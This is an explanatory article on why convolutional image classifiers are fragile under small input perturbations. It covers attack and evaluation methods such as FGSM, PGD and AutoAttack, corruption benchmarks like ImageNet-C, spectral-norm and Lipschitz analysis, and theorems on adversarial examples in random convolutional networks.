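# Why convolution layers in image networks are fragile under small input changes, and how much redesigned convolutions help

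## What a convolution layer computes and how its fragility is measured

A convolutional neural network is a computer model for recognising images, and its convolution layers (Conv2d in most programming libraries) perform most of its computation. A convolution layer slides small arrays of learned numbers, called filters or kernels, over an image and outputs a weighted sum of the pixel values at each position. A network stacks many of these layers and ends with one score per category.

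Image networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change that a person would barely notice, or would blame on a poor camera, can switch their answer from one category to another. When an attacker computes the change to cause this error, the altered image is an adversarial example. Researchers call accidental changes common corruptions, and these include blur from an out-of-focus lens, fog, and heavy JPEG compression. Engineers have tried to reduce this fragility partly with different training and partly with redesigned convolution layers. How much a redesign appears to help depends a good deal on how one measures fragility.

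### The weighted sum

The input to a convolution layer is a stack of grids, or channels. A colour image has three (red, green and blue); deeper in a network there may be hundreds. Write $x_{c,m,n}$ for the value in input channel $c$ at row $m$ and column $n$. The layer then computes

$$y_{o,i,j} = b_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=0}^{k-1}\sum_{v=0}^{k-1} w_{o,c,u,v}\; x_{c,\;si+u-p,\;sj+v-p}$$

where $o$ numbers the output channels, $k$ is the width of the kernel, and the weights $w$ and offsets $b$ come from training. The stride $s$ is the step by which the kernel moves. The padding $p$ is the width of a border of zeros around the input, so that the kernel can also sit over the edge pixels. Each output channel has its own kernel, which spans all the input channels, and the layer uses the same weights at every position.

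An input $H$ pixels high gives an output of height $\lfloor (H+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$. With a 3×3 kernel ($k=3$) and padding $p=1$, a 224×224 image stays at 224×224 with stride $s=1$ and shrinks to 112×112 with stride $s=2$.

Take a single channel, a single position and a 3×3 kernel that responds to vertical edges:

$$\text{pixels}=\begin{pmatrix}100&110&120\\100&110&120\\100&110&120\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{kernel}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

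The left column contributes 100 × (−4) = −400, the middle column contributes 0, and the right column contributes 120 × 4 = 480. These sum to an output of 80, a modest response to a slight brightening from left to right.

Suppose an attacker can change every pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Raising the left column to 108 and lowering the right to 112 cuts the output by four fifths, to 16. If the same 8 steps go up or down at random, the output typically moves by about 28 (the standard deviation, 8 × √12) instead of 64. The first change does more damage because each pixel moves in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so all the effects on the output add up. A deeper layer with 64 input channels sums over 576 values at each position, so an attacker can combine many more small changes in this way.

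In a network, a convolution is usually combined with a normalisation step, which rescales each channel, and an activation function. Batch normalisation, a common choice, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. All of these values are fixed after training, so at test time convolution and batch normalisation together form one linear map plus a constant. The activation function makes the network nonlinear; the most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A pooling layer may follow, which keeps the maximum or average of each small window and, with a stride of 2, halves the resolution. After many repetitions of these steps, a final linear layer turns the remaining features into class scores, known as logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

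### Worst case and average case

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines separate measures of robustness to common corruptions and to adversarial examples. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on corrupted test images, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's worst-case accuracy over all small changes to an image, including changes that would almost never occur by chance.

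Random testing is a poor way to find that minimum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Estimating an average takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

Any claim about the worst case needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The goal is usually to cause any wrong answer. The attacker usually has the whole network, including its weights, which is called the white-box setting. Security engineers have long held that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle here.

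What the attacker may do is nearly always a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the difference between the altered image and the original. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 norm as a tiny change to all of them.

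Radii such as 8/255 come from the way computers store images. Each colour value is usually an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and networks commonly take these numbers divided by 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the radii that most later papers use. They are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

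The two CIFAR-10 radii are far from equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Accuracy under one norm therefore cannot substitute for accuracy under the other.

Researchers use small norm bounds for convenience, and none seem to think that real attackers stay within them. *RobustBench* treats robustness at these radii as necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a network that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite objection, that the standard attack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly every one. This counts against using 8/255 to represent a stealthy attack, but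 it matters less when the purpose is to compare two layers under the same attack.

### Attacks, and training against them

The simplest attack in common use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class $y$ a low probability. The attacker holds the weights still and asks which way each pixel should move to raise the loss:

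$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attack shifts every pixel value by the full allowance $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. It applies the method from the edge example to the whole network and needs only one gradient computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a convolutional network on a preprocessed CIFAR-10 to 87.15%.

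One large step is a crude way to climb a curved surface, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. After each step of size $\alpha$ it moves the image back inside the permitted region if the step has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection onto the set of images within the radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, which the team took as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better.

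It was too optimistic as a guide to testing other people's defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two details of ordinary PGD. The first is the fixed step size, since a poor choice makes the loss level off early. The second is the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to move in. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, was enough to make the attack work again.

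Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, and the second is the same attack with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. For all but two, the robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10% lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

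Adversarial training turns these attacks into a source of training data. At every step the trainer attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

with $S$ the set of permitted perturbations. PGD handles the inner maximum approximately and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. A PGD attack of ten steps needs ten extra gradient computations for each batch of images, which makes the method expensive. Their CIFAR-10 network of 2017 kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack in their tests. By 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry on the *RobustBench* leaderboard had reached 66.56% at 8/255, against 92.23% on clean images. Both figures are history by now, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy gives a sense of the problem.

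### Gradient masking

A network can withstand a gradient attack without being robust if its gradients are useless to the attacker. This is called gradient masking. The network still has as many adversarial examples as before, but the usual way of finding them no longer works.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which a defence can mask gradients. A step that is not differentiable, or is numerically unstable, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness at test time makes each gradient a noisy sample. A long internal loop makes gradients explode or vanish. The paper examines nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference, and finds that seven relied on masking. Attacks adapted to each design broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Five of the seven ended with between 0% and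 5% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255.

A redesigned convolution layer may well contain a hard threshold, injected noise, or an iterative estimate in place of the plain sum, and each of these can unintentionally mask gradients. *RobustBench* excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

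There are warning signs. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not raise the success rate.

Any one of these signs is reason to suspect gradient masking, but finding none of them proves little. Many papers have nonetheless taken their absence to mean that a defence does not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample: a defence that passes the whole checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking.

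### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

For common corruptions the standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

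Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, so the 50,000 validation images yield 3.75 million test images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). The rules discourage training on the corruptions, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog reveals little about how it will perform on corruptions it hasn't seen.

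Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With $E^f_{s,c}$ the error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error is

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

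Papers usually give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

The weakness of this measure is that it counts all errors on corrupted images, including those the network would have made without the corruption. A network with better clean accuracy therefore gets a lower mCE even if corruption hurts it just as much. AlexNet errs on 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on 23.9%, which is 19.6 points fewer. If every corruption raised ResNet-50's error rate by as many points as it raises AlexNet's, ResNet-50's error rate on each corruption would be 19.6 points below AlexNet's, and its mCE would be about 75. Its actual mCE is 76.7, so its apparent gain in robustness over AlexNet is no more than its better clean accuracy alone would produce.

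Relative mCE removes the effect by subtracting the clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

and then averaging over the 15 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise AlexNet's error averages 88.6%, a rise of 45.1 points over its clean error. ResNet-50 averages about 71%, which is much better in absolute terms, but that is a rise of 47 points. Its relative score for this corruption is 104, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern across much of the first generation of networks:

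| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both corruption measures, so clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage. Relative mCE can be misleading, however, because a network that already misclassifies most clean images has little accuracy left to lose and can score well for that reason alone. Both corruption measures should therefore be read together with the clean error.

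mCE figures from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) divides by the errors of its own baseline model instead of AlexNet's, so its figures are on a different scale. Many groups have also tuned their methods with these 15 corruptions in mind, so newer test sets use different ones. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes ImageNet-C̄, which has ten corruptions, including plasma noise, checkerboards and sparkles.

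### What each kind of evidence can establish

Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers close in on it from two sides. An attack that succeeds settles the matter for its image. One that fails leaves open whether a better attack would have worked. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation up to the radius changes the answer, and the share of images that are both correct and certified is a lower bound:

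$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a network has 60% accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 35%. Its true robust accuracy is between these two figures, and the range can be narrowed from above by a stronger attack or from below by a tighter proof.

A wide gap is normal for a network trained without regard to certification. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. Training with heavy augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool but impossible to prove anything useful about, while a linear classifier is easy to certify but may still have tiny safe radii. They add that a certificate concerns only stability. If the network misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays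 wrong throughout the neighbourhood, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly. Many certificates rest on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a single linear layer and Euclidean length, this constant is the layer's spectral norm.

Proofs about convolution in general apply more widely than a certificate for one network, because they hold for every layer that meets their assumptions. Those assumptions are also their main weakness, since a theorem about a linear layer or a network with random weights may not show how large the effect is in a trained network with dozens of layers.

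Experimenters can measure how fragile a trained network is by probing it. For example, they might add noise of a single spatial frequency at a time and record which frequencies harm its performance most. The results describe that network fairly directly, but they don't identify the cause of its fragility, because the layer design, training images and training procedure all shaped its weights.

To isolate the effect of a convolution layer, researchers train two networks that differ only in that layer. This comparison is the closest thing the field has to a controlled experiment, and most claims for redesigned convolutions rely on it. The networks need equal training and roughly equal size. If the difference between them is small, researchers also need to train each one several times, because results vary somewhat between runs of the same network. The comparison measures the layer's effect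 only under the training recipe used. A gain in a network trained on clean images may shrink or disappear with adversarial training or heavy augmentation.

Studies that compare whole architectures, by contrast, cover the large networks that people deploy, and can measure the effect of a layer against that of more data or a bigger model. But networks with different layers mostly also differ in size, training data and training schedule, so a ranking alone isn't enough to show that the convolution caused the result.

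## What mathematics proves about convolution and small perturbations

### One filter

The arithmetic of the edge-detecting kernel works for a filter of any size. String out all $n$ weights of a filter as one list $w$, and let each input value change by at most $\varepsilon$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the output by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. As with that kernel, the shift is largest when the changes follow the signs of the weights, $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the typical shift under random signs is the standard deviation of the sum:

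$$\text{worst case: }\ \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random signs: }\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

The first layer of an image network commonly uses 7×7 filters over three colour channels, so each filter has 147 weights. If every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.031$, the worst perturbation shifts the filter's output by 0.031 × 147 × 0.05, or about 0.23. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically shifts it by about 0.031 × √147 × 0.05, or 0.019. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of √147, about 12.

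Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this growth. If the weights have an average magnitude $m$, the worst shift is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The effect of random noise grows only with $\sqrt n$. The ratio of the worst shift to the noise effect is at most $\sqrt n$, which a filter reaches when all its weights have the same magnitude. The edge kernel has a ratio of only 2.3 because three of its weights are zero and the rest are uneven.

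When the Euclidean length of a perturbation is limited to $r$, the most effective perturbation points along the weight vector $w$ and shifts the output by $r\|w\|_2$. A random perturbation of the same length typically shifts it by $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt n$, so the ratio is $\sqrt n$ whatever the weights. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between these two. If an attacker of a linear classifier with $d$ inputs can only use a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be without the restriction. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

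Trained networks also show a gap of this kind. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) made one network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, almost five times as strong, caused errors on only 4.3% of images. The network had no convolution layers; it was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

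Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial training, because its average effect on any weighted sum is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of images, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%.

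### A whole layer, one frequency at a time

A convolution layer computes thousands of these sums at once. Since all of them are linear, one large matrix $M$ describes the layer, and a perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes the output by $M\delta$. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a perturbation:

$$\|M\| = \max_{\delta\neq0}\frac{\|M\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

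It equals the largest singular value of $M$. The singular values are the factors by which $M$ stretches a particular set of mutually perpendicular input directions.

Computing a convolution layer's singular values directly is impractical because the layer's matrix is so large. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 grid, it is 65,536 × 65,536. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to find the values without constructing the matrix. The method assumes a stride of 1 and a circular convolution, in which a kernel that runs off one edge of the image continues from the opposite edge.

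Under this assumption, wave patterns pass through the layer in a very simple way. Shifting a (complex) wave by one pixel only multiplies it by a number of size 1. A convolution adds up weighted, shifted copies of its input, so a wave comes out as the same wave multiplied by a single number. For one channel on an $n\times n$ grid, the multiplier of the wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across is the kernel's Fourier transform:

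$$\hat w(u,v)=\sum_{p,q} w_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/n}$$

The singular values of the layer are the magnitudes $|\hat w(u,v)|$, one for each frequency.

The 3×3 Laplacian kernel has 4 at its centre, −1 at the four nearest neighbours and 0 at the corners. Its transform is

$$\hat w(u,v)=4-2\cos(2\pi u/n)-2\cos(2\pi v/n)$$

The kernel multiplies a constant image ($u=v=0$) by 0 and a checkerboard of single pixels ($u=v=n/2$) by 8. At a checkerboard pixel of value 1, the four neighbours are −1, and the output is 4 + 4 = 8. No pattern has a larger multiplier, so the spectral norm is 8.

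White noise contains all frequencies in equal strength, and this kernel amplifies it by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. Over the whole output, the worst perturbation is therefore only 1.8 times as effective as a random one. The much larger gap of $\sqrt n$ applies to a single number computed from many inputs, such as a class score at the end of a network.

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single multiplier. Its entry for output channel $c$ and input channel $d$ is the Fourier transform, at that frequency, of the kernel that connects $d$ to $c$. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices taken together. If 64 input channels feed one output channel through the Laplacian kernel, the matrix for the checkerboard frequency is a row of 64 eights. Its only singular value is 8 × √64 = 64, which makes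 the layer's spectral norm eight times larger than with one input channel.

The calculation takes on the order of $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$ steps for $m$ channels, compared with $n^6m^3$ by brute force. For the 64-channel layer above, that is roughly a million times fewer steps. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) has since removed the logarithmic factor by using the convolution's shift symmetry more directly.

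An earlier shortcut, which Yoshida and Miyato used in 2017, was to rearrange the kernel into a small matrix and take its largest singular value. Sedghi and colleagues warn that this value often differs considerably from the true spectral norm. For the Laplacian, the rearranged kernel is a single column of nine numbers with a norm of √20 (about 4.5), little more than half the true value of 8.

Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the Fourier result is only approximate for them. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives a way to correct the circular values. The correction can be tiny, as with the Laplacian on a 32×32 image, whose spectral norm is 7.98 with zero padding and 8 with wrap-around.

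Sedghi and colleagues found spectral norms well above 1 in trained networks. The convolution layers of a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had norms between 2.5 and 2.8. In a pretrained ResNet released by Google, most of the layers with kernels larger than 1×1 had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, and the layers nearest the input had the largest norms. Accuracy doesn't seem to depend on norms this large. When the researchers repeatedly cut the CIFAR-10 network's norms to 0.5 during training, its test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. However, they did not test the network against attacks, and its batch normalisation could rescale each layer's output, so the experiment cannot show that the network became more robust.

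### From one layer to a network

The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, does for a whole network what the spectral norm does for one layer. For a chain of layers, an upper bound on it follows one layer at a time. The first convolution turns a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ into a change of length at most $\|M_1\|\,\|\delta\|$. ReLU cannot enlarge this change, because two numbers are never further apart after their negative values become zero. The second convolution stretches what arrives by at most $\|M_2\|$, and so on through all $K$ layers:

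$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\le\;\|M_1\|\times\|M_2\|\times\cdots\times\|M_K\|$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states this result for any network of linear or convolution layers whose activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the layer-by-layer argument to the study of adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues recount that Szegedy's group treated a network as a sequence of operators, bounded how much each could magnify a perturbation, and found that the bounds were very large.

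In a plain chain of 30 layers, each with a spectral norm of 2.5, multiplying the norms gives an upper bound of about 870 billion on how much a perturbation can grow. This does not mean that any perturbation actually grows by that factor. Growth would reach the bound only if each layer turned the pattern it stretches most into exactly the pattern that the next layer stretches most.

This can fail badly even with two small kernels, such as a Laplacian followed by a 3×3 average (nine weights of 1/9) with no activation between them.

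| Input pattern | Factor from the Laplacian | Factor from the average | Factor from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes one pixel wide | 4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

The Laplacian has norm 8 and the averaging filter has norm 1, so the product bound is 8. The norm of the two combined is 4/3, attained by the stripes. It is smaller than the bound because the averaging suppresses the checkerboard that the Laplacian amplifies.

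Activations loosen the product bound further. At any given image, ReLU sets many values to zero, and small changes to those values don't affect later layers. The product bound doesn't include this effect because it must hold for all inputs. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) computed bounds that hold near a single image by tracking which values are zero. For AlexNet and VGG-16, another early convolutional network, these local bounds were tighter than the global ones.

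Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared a theoretical bound on amplification with measured amplification for the convolutional parts of AlexNet and GoogleNet. Their bound is generally tighter than the plain product of the layers' bounds. Measured in squared length, it was still about 1,000 times larger than the greatest local amplification they could find numerically, which was itself about 1,000 times larger than the amplification they observed between ImageNet images. In ordinary length, each gap is a factor of about 30.

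So a small product proves that a network is stable, but a large one doesn't show whether it is stable or fragile. The bounds of Szegedy and colleagues therefore don't prove that deep convolutional networks must be fragile. The product bound is more useful as a reason to build layers with a spectral norm of 1, because the product is then also 1.

### Random convolutional networks

Proving that a network is fragile requires showing that a small adversarial perturbation exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) does this for convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training.

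The network in their theorem has $t$ circular convolution layers followed by one weighted sum, and the sign of the result is its answer to a yes-or-no question. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, scaled in a standard way so that values neither blow up nor die out from layer to layer. The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

- the depth $t$ stays constant as the image grows;
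- the number of channels does not increase too sharply from one layer to the next;
- every layer, including the input, has at least on the order of $\log P$ channels, where $P$ is the number of positions in the image;
- the activation function is smooth, is zero at zero, has bounded first and second derivatives, and is never nearly flat at both $r$ and $-r$.

Write $N$ for the total number of input values, and take any input $x$ whose values all lie between −1 and 1. With a probability of at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer. If most of the values are not close to zero, $\|x\|$ is of order $\sqrt N$, so the step is a tiny part of the input's length:

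$$\|\delta\| = O\!\left(\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

This distance comes from the same arithmetic as for a single filter. Suppose a classifier scores an image $x$ by $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a random direction of length 1. Such a direction is almost perpendicular to any given image, so the score is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt N$. A perturbation along $w$ changes the score by the perturbation's length, so a length of about $\|x\|/\sqrt N$ is enough to cancel the score. A much shorter perturbation would not work for this classifier, which is why Daniely and Mehalel call their distance essentially optimal. For a 224×224 colour image, $N$ is 150,528, so $\|x\|/\sqrt N$ is 1/388 of the image's length.

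The proof has three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability. Let $H$ be the network's output before taking the sign.

1. The output is not large: $|H(x)|\le a$ for some constant $a$.
2. The output is sensitive to the input: the gradient $\nabla H(x)$ has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. This sensitivity persists nearby: within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

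Together they give the result in a few lines. Suppose that $H(x)$ is positive and move the input so as to reduce it. By the second and third lemmas, the gradient's length is at least $2C/3$ throughout the neighbourhood. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than $a$, so the output becomes negative. Daniely and Mehalel then use the same estimates to show that a single straight step is enough.

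The third lemma depends on the singular values of a random convolution. Daniely and Mehalel use the same Fourier splitting as Sedghi and colleagues, in which the layer acts as a small random matrix at each frequency. Standard results show that the singular values of such a matrix stay within fixed limits (0.05 and 30 in this proof) except with a very small probability. There are as many frequencies as positions, but the assumption of $\log P$ channels makes exceeding the limits at any one frequency so unlikely that it probably happens at none.

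The layers in this theorem therefore have bounded spectral norms, but the network is still fragile. Its input has a length of order $\sqrt N$ while its output is of order 1, so even with modest amplification, a change that is tiny relative to the input can cancel the output. A small Lipschitz constant protects a network only if its scores are also well separated.

A year earlier, Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, reached a weaker conclusion with a very different argument. Daniely applies the same rotation to the vector of channel values at every position. Because the first layer's weights are random, the rotated input is as likely to get each answer as the original. In many dimensions, any sizeable set of rotations comes very close to almost all the others. So if a sizeable share of the rotated inputs gets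 each answer, nearly every one of them is close to an input with the opposite answer.

The distance in this theorem depends mainly on the number of channels per position, $d$, not on the total number of inputs. For an input with 64 channels and 56×56 positions, leaving constants aside, the guaranteed distance is $\|x\|/8$ for any input and $\|x\|/64$ for a typical one, while the distance in the 2026 result is on the order of $\|x\|/448$. The 2025 proof also shows only that the adversarial example exists, not how to find it. However, it covers ReLU and does not limit how much wider one layer can be than the one before it. For activations that are odd functions, such as the arctangent, only the first layer has to be a random convolution, and the rest of the network can have any layered design.

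### How far the theorems reach

The most serious limitation is the assumption of random weights. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every image, so scores start out small. Training aligns the weights with features of the images, and the scores of correct classes grow. Daniely cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues (2022) and Melamed and colleagues (2023) that adversarial examples exist in trained networks, but these networks have only two layers.

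The 2026 theorem does not cover ordinary colour photographs, either. It requires the number of channels to be at least a constant times the natural logarithm of the number of positions. A 224×224 image has 50,176 positions, whose natural logarithm is 10.8, so three colour channels are too few even if the constant is 1. The first layer of ResNet-50 also increases the number of channels from three to 64, while even the most lenient form of the proof allows the number to double at most.

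The minimum sensitivity that the proof guarantees also falls with each added layer. For softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, shifted to pass through zero, each layer divides the guaranteed squared length of the gradient by 40. For a three-layer network of this type, the proof's constants give an upper bound of about 1.2 million on the step length, while a 224×224 colour image with values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem therefore describes how the distance scales as images grow without limit, but gives no usable figure for a real image. Actual steps are probably far shorter, since the proof makes little attempt to keep its constants small.

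Excluding ReLU seems the least important restriction, because Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU, and the 2025 theorem already covers it, though at a greater distance.

### Whether convolution is the cause

The first theorems of this kind covered fully connected networks. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved one for random networks whose layers narrow with depth. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) largely removed the condition on width, and Montanari and Wu (2023) removed it entirely.

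| Theorem | Type of network | Activation | Distance, up to constants and logarithms | Method for finding the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | Fully connected | ReLU | $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt N$ | Gradient descent in small steps |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt N$ | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU or odd | $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, often less | None |
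| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Smooth | $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt N$ | One gradient step |

The convolutional distance in the last row only matches the fully connected one from 2020. Daniely's definition of a convolution includes fully connected layers as a special case, in which the kernel is as wide as the whole input. These theorems therefore give no reason to think that replacing convolution with another weighted sum would remove the fragility. In both types of network, a very large number of inputs feed into each score.

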